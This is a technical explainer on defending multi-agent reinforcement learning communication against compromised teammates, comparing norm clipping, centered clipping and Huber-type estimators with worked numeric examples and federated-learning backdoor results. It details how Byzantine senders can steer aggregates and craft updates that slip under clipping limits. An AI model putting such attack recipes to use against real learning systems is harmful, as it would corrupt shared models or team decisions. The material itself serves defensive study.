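# Norm clipping, centered clipping and M-estimation of messages from teammates

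## What a receiving agent does with its teammates' messages

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. Each agent has a policy, a trained function (usually a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Usually no agent observes the whole environment. For example, a car at a junction may observe only the cells next to it. Designers therefore often let the agents communicate by having each agent send a message, which is a vector of numbers, at every time step. In many systems, nobody specifies what the messages should contain, and the agents learn what the numbers mean during training.

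The receiving agent combines these vectors into a single input for its policy, called the aggregate, usually by averaging or adding them. This works while every sender is honest, but a single compromised teammate can shift an average by any amount. Three methods limit the damage. Norm clipping caps each message's length, centered clipping caps its distance from a reference point, and Huber-type M-estimators give distant messages less weight.

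### From message to action

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, proposed a design called CommNet that shows the whole path. An encoder network turns agent j's view of the environment into a vector h_j, its hidden state, which is also its message. With J agents in the team, receiver j then computes

c_j = (1/(J−1)) · (sum of h_i over all other agents i).

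A second network takes the agent's hidden state h_j and the aggregate c_j and outputs a new hidden state. The agents can repeat this exchange for several rounds within one time step. After the last round, a decoder turns the hidden state into a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities.

In the simplest version, the second network is one layer, σ(H·h_j + C·c_j), where H and C are trained matrices and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If the average c_j shifts by a vector d, the input to σ shifts by C·d, and nothing in the formula limits d. The average also discards the senders' identities, since the order of the messages makes no difference. This is convenient for teams whose membership changes, but it means the receiver cannot discount later messages from a teammate that sent a bad one.

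The gains from communication are large. In one test by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, up to ten cars cross a junction on a 14 × 14 grid, and each car observes only the 3 × 3 block around it. A run fails if any two cars collide within 40 steps. The simplest networks failed in 20.6% of runs without communication and in 2.2% with CommNet. Cars with no vision succeeded 90% of the time. They had only the messages to rely on, so the result also indicates how much harm a false message could do. Many of the learned communication vectors had a length close to zero, while others formed distinct clusters. Honest messages can therefore differ a good deal in length, which matters for any rule that judges a message by its length.

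Averaging remains a standard design. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, describes CommNet's version as a natural and scalable way to add communication. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent sum or average over the neighbours within radio range and pass the result on over several hops. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, write the general case as three functions. A message policy produces the outgoing vector, a communication protocol combines the incoming ones, and an action policy uses the result; robust aggregation changes only the communication protocol.

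### The threat model

A receiver combines n messages, k of which come from compromised teammates. The attacker acts at execution time, after training, when the networks no longer change. It knows all the trained weights and the aggregation rule, reads the honest messages of the current time step before choosing its own, and can coordinate all k compromised senders. Each of these senders can send any vector. The receiver is honest but does not know which teammates are compromised.

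Researchers in distributed computing call such participants Byzantine. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that they know everything about the system and can collude. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) assumes much the same, and adds that the set of compromised participants stays fixed. Without that condition, a sender's past behaviour would be no use to a defence.

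Few real attackers will know this much. Xue and colleagues assume nearly the opposite: their attackers have no access to the victims' networks, do not coordinate, and are penalised for straying far from the message they would honestly have sent. The stronger model is still the right one for judging a defence, because a guarantee against an attacker who knows everything also covers one who knows less. Agents add a complication when they exchange several rounds of messages per time step, because the first round contaminates the hidden states of honest teammates, who pass the contamination on in the second. The count k therefore applies only to a single round of averaging.

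### Why the plain mean fails

Suppose a receiver drives a car and aggregates two-coordinate messages from five teammates by taking their mean. It has learned to go when the first coordinate of the aggregate is positive and to brake when it is negative. Four honest teammates send (4,1), (4,−1), (5,0) and (3,0), whose mean is (4,0). The fifth teammate is compromised and sends (−20,0). The first coordinates now add up to 16 − 20 = −4, so the mean of all five messages is (−0.8,0), which is 4.8 away from the honest mean, and the car brakes.

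The attacker can make the mean any vector u by sending n·u − S, where n is the number of messages and S is the sum of the honest ones. In the example, it sends 5·(−0.8,0) − (16,0) = (−20,0). To make the mean (0,10), it would send (−16,50). Blanchard and colleagues prove that one Byzantine participant can force any linear combination with non-zero weights to equal any vector it chooses. Fixed trust weights are therefore no defence unless the compromised teammate has weight zero, and the designer would have to know which teammate is compromised to set that weight. Summing instead of averaging makes the attack slightly easier, because the attacker then sends only u − S.

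Larger teams do not help either. A compromised message x moves the mean away from the honest mean μ by (x − μ)/n, so in a team twenty times the size, the attacker has to send a vector twenty times as far from μ to shift the mean by the same amount. It can easily do this if nothing limits the vector's length.

Instead of averaging, the receiver can pick the most central message, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that this fails as soon as two attackers collude. With the five messages above, the rule works and the receiver picks (3,0). If a sixth teammate, also compromised, sends (−116,0), the mean of all six messages becomes (−20,0). The message nearest the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the receiver picks (−20,0), the first attacker's message. The threat model therefore has to include collusion.

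### Attacks on trained teams

The arithmetic shows what an attacker can do to the aggregate, but experiments are needed to show whether a wrong aggregate also ruins the team's behaviour. The first date from 2020. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a cooperative team, froze its policies, and replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward. In a task where six robots have to visit every free cell of a map, the average return of the cooperative robots fell from 67.1 to 45.6. It fell only to 58.6 when the selfish agent could not send messages, so more than half of the loss came through the messages. In a path-planning task with sixteen robots, the messages accounted for nearly all of the loss. The return fell from 29.1 to 28.0 with a silent intruder and to 8.9 with one that could send. The intruder competed with the others for limited rewards and misled them because this increased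 its own reward, although it had no instruction to sabotage anyone. The team recovered most of its return when Blumenkamp and Prorok let it train further against the intruder, but this remedy comes too late once the policies are in use.

The damage from a corrupted message depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, as an experiment by Xue and colleagues shows. Their team of three agents hunts prey on a grid and communicates through CommNet. They trained a network to sabotage the team by writing one agent's messages. At the start of training, when these were little more than the agent's normal messages with random noise, the team's return hardly fell. After training, it dropped by 40% in one version of the game and by 33% in the other.

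*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) tests an attacker that knows the victim's network and alters messages on their way to a single agent, moving each altered message by a distance of at most 1. In a traffic task with four junctions and up to twenty cars that share their raw observations, the attack raised the average number of collisions from 0.14 to as many as 22. It did far less harm to cars trained with RIAL, a method in which agents choose each message from a small fixed set. Their average rose from 0.16 collisions without an attack to 0.67 in the worst case.

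Unlike in the setting described above, the attacker tampers with messages in transit and controls no teammate, and the victim's network receives the messages side by side instead of as a mean. The small size of the changes still matters because the methods covered here limit how far a message can pull the aggregate, and a policy that a change of length 1 can disrupt may remain fragile even with that limit.

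### Breakdown point and bounded influence

The breakdown point is one of two standard measures that robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive bad data, has for rules that combine inputs. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) gives the finite-sample definition, which goes back to Donoho and Huber. It is the smallest fraction of the n inputs that an adversary must replace to be able to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean this fraction is 1/n, since one bad input suffices (*Robustness of deepest projection regression functional*, 2018). For the median of n numbers it is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n. With five messages, the breakdown point is 1/5 for the mean and 3/5 for the median.

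The median's breakdown point approaches 1/2 as n grows. This is the best possible for any translation-equivariant rule, meaning one whose output shifts by v whenever every input shifts by v. If half of the senders are compromised, they can send a copy of the honest messages shifted by a huge vector, and the receiver cannot tell which of the two equally good clusters is honest. A small team can reach this limit with one attacker. In the three-agent hunting game of Xue and colleagues, each honest agent hears from two teammates, one of them the attacker, so half of its incoming messages are bad from the start.

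Influence is about distance. The influence function describes how fast an estimate T moves when a small share ε of the data sits at a chosen point x:

IF(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [T((1−ε)·F + ε·δ_x) − T(F)] / ε.

Here F is the distribution of the honest data and δ_x puts all its weight on x. For the mean, the formula gives x − μ, which grows without bound as x moves away from μ. A rule has bounded influence if "no single contamination at any point can influence the statistic by an unlimited amount" (*A method for sparse and robust independent component analysis*, 2025). In a team of five, one message is a fifth of the data, which is not a small share, so the practical requirement is a fixed cap on how far one message can move the aggregate, however large its norm. The mean has no such cap. If the compromised teammate sends (−200,0) instead of (−20,0), the aggregate goes from (−0.8,0)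 to (−36.8,0).

Neither property guarantees a good aggregate. A receiver that ignores its teammates and always uses (0,0) never breaks down, and no message influences it. Karimireddy and colleagues criticize classical robust statistics on the same grounds, because it only required the output to stay finite. In their counterexample, an odd number of honest senders each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, even when nobody is cheating. This error harms a policy that has learned to act on averages. A useful rule has to stay close to the honest mean, (4,0) in the earlier example, both with and without an attacker.

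### What carries over from federated learning

Much of the work on such rules concerns a different problem, federated learning. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a way to train one model on data that never leave people's phones. In each round, a central server sends the current model to selected devices, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the result, called its update. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data. In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), the update is the change that a client made to the model's parameters, and the server adds the average change to the model. McMahan and colleagues did not address clients that send corrupted updates, but research on Byzantine robustness does.

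In a team of agents, the sending teammate corresponds to the client, its message to the update, and the receiving agent to the server. Each agent is the server for its own incoming messages, so a team of six has six servers, and a compromised teammate with private channels can send each of the others a different message.

The analogy with distributed training is weakest at the assumption the robustness proofs most depend on. Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest participants send independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient, the direction in which the model should change, so an update far from the rest is probably noise or an attack. Teammates observe different things from different places and have no common quantity to estimate. The one car that notices an obstacle may send the message that looks least like the others. A training server also combines updates over many rounds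 and can partly correct earlier errors in later ones. A receiving agent acts on its aggregate within the same time step, so a later correction may come too late to prevent a collision.

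## Clipping each message to a maximum length

Norm clipping puts a ceiling on the length of every incoming message and otherwise leaves the averaging alone. For a message m and a clipping radius τ, the receiver computes

clip(m) = m · min(1, τ/‖m‖),

where ‖m‖ is the length of m, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The receiver works out this length and divides τ by it. If the message is no longer than τ, the ratio is at least 1, the minimum is 1, and the message passes unchanged. If the message is longer, the ratio is below 1, and multiplying every coordinate by it gives a vector of length exactly τ that points in the same direction. A message of zeros has no ratio and stays as it is. The receiver needs to know nothing about the sender, and it handles each message separately.

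### How far one message can move the aggregate

Suppose the receiver averages n clipped messages and an attacker replaces one of them, m, with x. Only that term changes, so the mean moves by (clip(x) − clip(m))/n. Both clipped vectors have length at most τ, so their difference has length at most 2τ and the mean moves by at most 2τ/n. It moves that far when the honest message has length τ and the attacker sends one of length τ in the opposite direction. With k compromised teammates the limit is 2kτ/n, so a larger team is safer as long as the number of compromised members does not grow with it, whereas team size gives no protection without clipping.

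If a receiver adds its messages instead of averaging them, replacing one message can move the sum by up to 2τ, whatever the size of the team. With τ = 5, that limit is 10 for a team of five or a hundred, while the limit for the mean falls from 2 to 0.1. The sum of the honest messages may also grow with the team, which makes a shift of 10 matter less, but only if those messages point in roughly the same direction. If most of them are close to zero, as many were in CommNet, one compromised message of length τ can outweigh all the others.

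In the example of the five cars, a radius of 5 leaves the honest messages unchanged, since (4,1) and (4,−1) have length 4.12, (3,0) has length 3, and (5,0) has length 5. The attacker's (−20,0) has length 20, so the receiver multiplies it by 5/20 and gets (−5,0). The first coordinates add up to 16 − 5 = 11, and the aggregate is (2.2,0) instead of the honest mean (4,0). Clipping reduces the error from 4.8 to 1.8 and makes the first coordinate positive again. The attacker gains nothing by sending (−200,0), which also becomes (−5,0). If the fifth teammate had been honest and had sent (5,0), the mean would have been (4.2,0), so the attacker shifts the mean by 2, which is the maximum of 2τ/n.

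The mean of clipped messages never lies further than τ from the origin, even if every sender is compromised, so the breakdown point doesn't help judge this rule. Compromised senders can still make the mean (−5,0) when honest teammates would have produced (4,0).

### What a limit on length leaves open

Clipping preserves direction, so colluding attackers can all push the aggregate in the same direction with messages of the maximum length. If a second compromised teammate joins the five cars and also sends (−5,0), the aggregate of the six messages is (1,0). A third lowers it to (0.14,0), and a fourth to (−0.5,0), which reverses the sign. Clipping alters none of these messages because none is longer than an ordinary honest one.

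Honest messages can also be long. Suppose the fifth car is honest and sends (−20,0) because it alone has noticed an obstacle. The plain mean is then (−0.8,0), and the receiver correctly brakes. Clipping shortens the warning to (−5,0) and changes the aggregate to (2.2,0), the same result as with the false message.

Clipping also works poorly when the honest messages share a common offset. A trained network can easily produce one, for instance if its last layer adds a constant vector or can output only positive numbers. Adding (100,0) to the four honest messages gives (104,1), (104,−1), (105,0) and (103,0). The differences between them are unchanged, but the receiver now needs τ = 105 to avoid clipping any of them. The attacker can then send (−105,0) and move the aggregate from (104,0) to (62.2,0), an error of 41.8 instead of 1.8. Keeping τ = 5 is no better, because it clips both (105,0) and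 (103,0) to (5,0) and so removes the difference between them. Centered clipping avoids the problem by measuring length from a point near (100,0).

*The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is a general defect of a fixed radius. Under the paper's definition, a rule is robust if the squared distance between the aggregate and the honest mean is at most a constant times the average squared distance of the honest inputs from that mean. No constant is large enough once the receiver clips at a fixed radius, even if it then applies a robust rule instead of the mean. For example, if all honest senders send the same vector and that vector is longer than τ, the bound is zero. The rule would have to return the vector exactly, but clipping has already shortened it.

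The defect also appeared in an experiment by Allouah and colleagues with ten honest workers, whose sets of handwritten digits differed greatly, and three adversarial ones. Clipping at a fixed radius of 2 before applying a robust rule worked well against attackers who reversed the sign of their gradients, but failed completely against attackers who trained on false labels. They propose recomputing the radius from the lengths of the incoming vectors.

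Some networks already limit the length of messages, for example by rescaling every message to a fixed length or by applying a function such as tanh. Tanh keeps each coordinate between −1 and 1, so a message of d coordinates is no longer than √d. If the receiver rescales each incoming message to a fixed length, clipping adds nothing, because a radius above that length changes no message and a smaller one shrinks them all by the same factor. If the sender does the rescaling, a compromised teammate can skip it, so the receiver still has to clip. The same distinction appears in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023), where honest agents clip gradients from their own data to protect privacy and rely on a separate robust rule against Byzantine neighbours.

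### What clipping does to gradients during training

Clipping messages during training changes what the senders can learn. Training adjusts a sender's network using a gradient g, the rate at which the team's loss changes with each coordinate of the message the receiver uses. For a message shorter than τ, g passes back to the sender unchanged. For a longer one, clip(m) equals τ·m/‖m‖, and the chain rule turns g into (τ/‖m‖) · (g − (g·u)u), where u = m/‖m‖ is the direction of the message. This removes the part of the gradient that lies along the message and shrinks the rest. With τ = 5 and the message (−20,0), a gradient of (1,1) becomes (0,0.25). The sender therefore gets no signal about how long its message should be and only a weak one about its direction, so a network that often sends long messages may learn slowly. If the designer adds clipping only after training, the gradients are unaffected,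 but the receiver's policy has to act on shortened honest messages that it never saw in training.

### Federated experiments with a fixed radius

In federated learning, the server clips the clients' updates. Most experiments test clipping against backdoor attacks, which make a model give wrong answers on certain inputs but behave normally on all others. The early attacks relied on sending a very long update. Once a model has nearly finished training, the honest updates are close to zero, so an attacker who sends n·u can set the average of n updates to u and replace the server's model with its own in a single round.

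*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) includes an early test of clipping combined with random noise. Both steps come from differential privacy, a technique for hiding any one participant's contribution. The backdoor attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Lowering the clipping bound and adding noise enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

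Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, reached a more favourable result. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round, and the attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The attacker controlled one client in every round, knew the radius, and trained the client's model so that its update would still fit within the radius after scaling. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. A radius of 3 largely stopped the attack and barely reduced accuracy on the main task, but a radius of 5 did not stop it. Adding a little Gaussian noise at radius 5 weakened the attack further. The margin between the two radii is narrow, since the attacker shifted the average by only about 0.1 per round at radius 3 and 0.17 at radius 5. Sun and colleagues also warned that an attacker might find a more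 harmful update of the same length or spread the attack over several rounds.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduces the digit experiment and adds two text datasets, on which clipping worked less well. On Reddit comments, clipping to a radius of 10 left the backdoor working on 60% to 70% of the targeted inputs, depending on the task. On tweets, clipping to a radius of 15 left it working on 43%, and adding noise reduced this to 35%.

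Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, built attacks that stay within the clipping limit. After each stretch of training, their attacker moves its model back to within the permitted distance of the server's model, so clipping leaves its message unchanged. The attacks also targeted rare inputs, such as training the model to classify photographs of one airline's planes as trucks. With one attack every ten rounds, they succeeded against norm clipping and the four other defences tested. Attackers who could only alter their training data also succeeded against clipping, even though they made no attempt to stay within the limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that each attack of this kind adds part of the backdoor despite the clipping.

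*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) shows that much of the disagreement between the two groups arose because they had chosen different targets. In its experiments, a single compromised client could insert a backdoor in one round by scaling up its update 30 times on digits or 100 times on photographs. Clipping to radii of 4 and 5 prevented this, even when the attacker adapted to the limit. Against a client that attacked in every round, a fixed radius protected common inputs, such as ordinary 7s or green cars, with hardly any loss of accuracy, but had only a limited effect on rare inputs. Honest clients have correctly labelled examples of common inputs, so their updates undo the attack, but few or none of them have examples of the rare ones.

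This explanation matters for teams of agents too, because a clipped attack is weak only if honest messages counteract it. Suppose three teammates observe nothing and send (0,0), while one sees an obstacle and sends (−5,0). A compromised teammate that sends (5,0) cancels the warning, and with τ = 5 the receiver clips neither message. The slow build-up that Wang and colleagues describe applies less well to agents, because it relies on each clipped update having a lasting effect on the server's model. A receiving agent's networks no longer change, so a false message affects later time steps only through the agent's hidden state or the consequences of its actions.

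*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the most favourable assessment of norm clipping. It studied untargeted attacks, which try to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs, and argued that an attacker could realistically control no more than 0.1% of the clients in a large system. The strongest attacker it tested knew the maximum length and scaled its update to exactly that length. With up to 1% of clients compromised, norm clipping kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point on all three datasets. It did about as well as more elaborate rules whose computation grows with the square of the number of clients, and it needed no more computation per client than averaging. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm clipping and not at all with two of the more elaborate rules.

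Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of this robustness to how the server picks clients. It draws 25 to 50 of them per round from a pool of thousands, so many rounds contain no attacker. A receiving agent instead hears from the same few teammates at every time step, and one compromised sender among five is 20% of the senders. Shejwalkar and colleagues found effective attacks on norm clipping when 10% of the clients trained on poisoned data.

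Clipping remains a candidate defence because it requires little computation. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) proposes it as a possible, less computationally demanding substitute for Krum, a rule that keeps the one update closest to its nearest neighbours, but leaves the test to future work. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a broad comparison. They compromised 10% of the clients and first let the model train with the defence in place, because clipping also changes the honest updates of later rounds. The attackers did not know which rule the server used. They scaled up their updates in the one-round attacks. In the repeated attacks, they trained on poisoned data for up to 300 rounds without scaling. The table gives the percentage of attacked inputs on which the backdoor worked.

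| Attack | Data | Plain average | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, scaled | Photographs | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| One round, scaled | Handwriting | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Repeated, fixed visual trigger | Photographs | 58.2 | 48.9 |
| Repeated, fixed visual trigger | Handwriting | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Repeated, trigger split among attackers | Photographs | 37.8 | 9.5 |
| Repeated, rare inputs | Photographs | 46.6 | 46.8 |
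| Repeated, trigger optimised by a network | Photographs | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Clipping eliminated the attacks that relied on very long updates. It did little against the others, except for the attack that split the trigger among several attackers, which was already the weakest attack on photographs under plain averaging. With no attack, clipping lowered accuracy on the handwriting data only from 74.8% to 73.3%, while taking the median of each coordinate lowered it to 54.1%.

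## Centered clipping: limiting each message's distance from a reference point

Centered clipping measures each message from a reference point v instead of from the origin. If v lies close to the honest messages, the radius only has to cover the differences between them. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed the method for a server that trains a model on gradients from many workers. For a receiver with messages m_1 to m_n and a clipping radius τ, one pass has four steps:

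1. Subtract v from each message to get its deviation, m_i − v.
2. Shorten every deviation longer than τ to length τ, keeping its direction.
3. Average the n deviations.
4. Add this average to v.

In one line, the new reference point is

v + (1/n) · (sum over all i of (m_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖)).

The receiver can use this point as its aggregate or start another pass from it. Karimireddy and colleagues make one pass by default, starting from the previous round's aggregate. For an agent, this would be the aggregate from the previous time step. The receiver can also use another reference point, such as its own message.

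A single pass from the origin is the same as norm clipping. If no deviation is longer than τ, v cancels out and the result is the plain mean. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) describes the rule as behaving like the mean for points within the radius τ and like the median for outliers. With enough passes, a very large τ gives the mean, and a τ close to zero gives the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. For values in between, the passes converge to a Huber-type estimate.

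The computation for one pass is proportional to n, whereas Krum compares every pair of messages. The receiver can also process each message as it arrives, because the shortening depends only on that message, v and τ. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) shows that a robust rule can process messages one at a time only if it has some side information, which here is the reference point and the radius.

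### A worked example

The five cars again send (4,1), (4,−1), (5,0), (3,0) and the false message (−20,0). Suppose the previous aggregate was (3.5,0) and τ = 1.5. The honest deviations are (0.5,1), (0.5,−1), (1.5,0) and (−0.5,0). None is longer than 1.5, so they stay unchanged, while the attacker's deviation shrinks from (−23.5,0) to (−1.5,0). The five deviations now average (0.1,0), so the new aggregate is (3.6,0). The honest mean is (4,0), so the error is 0.4, compared with 1.8 for norm clipping at radius 5 and 4.8 for the plain mean.

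A second pass from (3.6,0) gives (3.62,0). Further passes approach (3.625,0) and never reach the honest mean, because the attacker contributes a deviation of (−1.5,0) in every pass.

The result is much worse from a cold start at (0,0). All five messages are more than 1.5 away from the reference point, so the pass shortens them all and the aggregate is only about (0.88,0). The attacker causes the smaller part of this error, since the four honest messages alone would have given (1.48,0). Three more passes give (1.75,0), (2.55,0) and (3.13,0), and the seventh reaches (3.62,0). One pass can never move the reference point by more than τ, so a receiver that makes a single pass lags behind the honest messages if they change abruptly from one time step to the next.

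Centered clipping solves the problem of a common offset. If we add (100,0) to the honest messages and the reference point, the aggregate with the same false message is (103.6,0). The error is still 0.4, compared with 41.8 under norm clipping.

However, centered clipping does worse than norm clipping when a lone warning is honest. If (−20,0) is a true warning, the centered-clipping aggregate of (3.6,0) is even further from the correct decision than norm clipping's (2.2,0).

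### How far an attacker can move the result

A short calculation bounds the error for a team of any size, provided the pass shortens no honest message. Let d be the distance from v to the honest mean. The n − k honest deviations add up to n − k times the vector from v to the honest mean, and the k compromised ones add up to a vector no longer than kτ. After one pass, the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean is therefore at most

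(k/n) · (d + τ).

In the example this is (1/5) · (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.4, so the attacker has done the most damage it can. Each pass multiplies the error of the starting point by k/n and adds at most kτ/n. If the receiver repeats the pass many times, the bound on the error approaches kτ/(n − k), which is 0.375 in the example.

An attacker can bias centered clipping with messages small enough to escape clipping. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives a case in which the reference point and every honest input are 0, and the k Byzantine inputs among the n total all equal τ/2. The rule clips nothing and returns the plain mean, which is wrong by kτ/(2n) after any number of passes. A rule that returned the value shared by the majority would give exactly 0. With a fixed radius, centered clipping therefore has the same formal defect as norm clipping, which is that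 no constant multiple of the spread among honest inputs bounds its error.

Repeating the pass can also help the attackers when they make up half of the team. Suppose a team has four honest cars and four compromised ones that all send (−20,0). One pass from (3.5,0) gives (3,0), a second gives (2.69,0), and a third gives (2.46,0). Each pass moves the reference point closer to the attackers' message. A receiver that stops after one pass always stays within 1.5 of where it started.

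### The definition of a robust aggregator

Instead of asking only that the error stay finite, Karimireddy and colleagues define robustness by how close the aggregate is to the honest mean. They consider n random vectors, of which at most a fraction δ are compromised. The honest ones are independent, and the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most ρ². Let x̄ be the mean of the honest vectors and x̂ the output of the rule. The rule is a (δ_max, c)-robust aggregator if, for every δ up to δ_max,

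E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²,

where E denotes the expected value and c is a constant. If nobody is compromised, δ is zero and the rule must return the exact mean. It must also do so if all honest vectors are identical, because then ρ is zero. Between these extremes, the permitted error grows with the number of attackers and with the disagreement among honest senders.

No rule can do better than an error of order δρ². To prove this, Karimireddy and colleagues compare two situations. In the first, everyone is honest, and each sender sends the large value ρ/√δ with probability δ/2 and 0 otherwise. In the second, honest senders always send 0 and attackers imitate the rare large values. At least half of the time, there are enough attackers to reproduce exactly what an honest group would send, so the receiver cannot tell the two situations apart. The correct answers differ by ρ√δ/2, so any output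 is wrong in at least one situation. This is the general form of the problem of the lone warning. If honest teammates occasionally send extreme messages, an attacker can copy them, and a better formula for combining the messages will not help.

### Theorem IV and its constants

The main guarantee for centered clipping is Theorem IV of the 2021 paper. It assumes that δ is at most 0.1 and that the honest vectors are independent draws from the same distribution. If v_0 is the starting point and v_l the result after l passes, then

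E‖v_l − x̄‖² ≤ (9.7δ)^l · 3 · E‖v_0 − x̄‖² + 4000δρ².

The first term is what remains of the starting error, and it shrinks by a factor of 9.7δ with every pass. The second term remains after any number of passes and has the form the definition requires, with c = 4000.

The proof begins with a simple case. If every honest vector has length at most ρ, the receiver can clip all inputs to length ρ and average them. The honest vectors pass unchanged, and a fraction δ of clipped attackers moves the average by about δρ, so the squared error is of order δ²ρ². The full proof has to cover honest vectors that are only close to each other on average, so some of them will lie outside any given radius. It splits the error after one pass into three parts:

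- The first part is the bias from shortening honest vectors. Its square is at most of order (ρ² + B²)²/τ², where B² bounds the expected squared distance from the starting point to μ, the expected value of an honest vector.
- The second is the random variation of the honest average, which is at most 2δρ² because it decreases with the number of senders.
- The third comes from the attackers and is of order δ²(τ² + B²).

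A larger radius reduces the bias but gives the attackers more room. The proof balances the two by choosing

τ² = 4(1 − δ) · (4ρ² + (4/3)B²) / (√3 · δ).

With this radius, the squared distance to μ after one pass is at most 8δB² + 22δρ². If the starting point is about as far from μ as honest vectors are from each other (B = ρ) and one sender in ten is compromised (δ = 0.1), this bound is 3ρ², so one pass is enough from a good starting point.

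This step requires the starting point to be statistically independent of the honest vectors, but it no longer is once the receiver has computed it from them. The proof therefore splits the inputs at random, using two thirds to find a good starting point in repeated passes and the remaining third for one final pass. All the attackers might fall in the same part, so the compromised fraction can rise to 1.5δ in the larger part and 3δ in the smaller one, which accounts for much of the increase in the constants. Karimireddy and colleagues regard the split as a technicality, expect the ordinary procedure to have a similar guarantee, and did not try to optimise the constants.

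The constants are too large for the bound to be very informative about a team of agents. Suppose one of ten messages is compromised and the honest ones are random draws from the four vectors in the example. Then ρ² is 2 and the second term is 4000 · 0.1 · 2 = 800, which permits an error of about 28, seven times the length of the honest mean. The second term falls below ρ² only when fewer than one sender in 4,000 is compromised. The radius in the proof is also much larger than the example needs. With δ = 0.1 and B = ρ, it is 10.5ρ, or about 15, whereas a radius of 1.5 let every honest message through.

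Convergence is also slow near the limit. At δ = 0.1, the factor 9.7δ is 0.97, so each pass removes only 3% of the first term. Karimireddy and colleagues give 100 · log(3B²/(δρ²)) as a sufficient number of passes, which is about 800 when the starting point is ten times as far away as the typical distance between honest vectors.

The theorem requires at least ten messages for each compromised one, so it gives small teams no guarantee. With one compromised sender among five, δ is 0.2, twice the permitted maximum, and the factor 9.7δ would be 1.94, so the bound would nearly double with every pass. Centered clipping may still work in small teams, and the bound of (k/n) · (d + τ) still holds for five cars. But that bound depends on a reference point near the honest mean and a radius that lets all honest messages through, and the receiver cannot check either condition without knowing who is honest.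 *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* attaches similar conditions to the theorem, requiring a reference point close to the honest mean and a radius chosen to match.

Assuming identical distributions is also a problem, because teammates' messages are not identically distributed. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a definition that needs no assumption about randomness. It requires the error to be at most a constant times the largest distance between any honest message and the honest mean. They show that centered clipping satisfies this definition, but again only if at most a tenth of the senders are compromised.

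### The experiments of 2021

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the rule on image classification, using τ = 100 and a single pass unless they stated otherwise. For one test without attackers, they took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and made each class half as common as the one before, so the two most common classes accounted for about 75% of the images. They divided the images among 16 workers, each of which computed its gradients from one image at a time.

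Gradients from the same class resemble each other, so the most central gradient almost always comes from a common class. With the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, accuracy stopped at 75% because the model had learned only the two most common classes. Accuracy was not limited to 75% with centered clipping or with the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each coordinate before averaging. This is stronger evidence against the median-type rules than for centered clipping, because a radius of 100 may have clipped few gradients or none, making the rule nearly or exactly the plain mean. The experiment suggests that in teams of agents, a median-type rule can suppress rare but important messages even when every teammate is honest.

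The main test with attackers used 25 workers and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attackers used two crude methods, corrupting the gradients (bit flipping) and training on false labels (label flipping), and two subtler ones. In "a little is enough", the false gradients differ from the honest mean by about one standard deviation, so they look like ordinary noise. In inner-product manipulation, the attackers send a small vector that points away from the honest mean. Five workers were Byzantine in the first three attacks and 11 in the last, although an appendix to the paper gives 11 for all four.

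Centered clipping achieved the best accuracy in almost all of these experiments. Against the two subtle attacks, its accuracy was very close to that of training without attackers. The fractions of attackers, 0.2 and 0.44, are well above the theorem's limit of 0.1, so the rule worked even though its guarantee did not apply. Later researchers have also tested it above this limit. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), for example, uses centered clipping as the robust rule in a CIFAR-10 experiment with 5 Byzantine clients out of 25.

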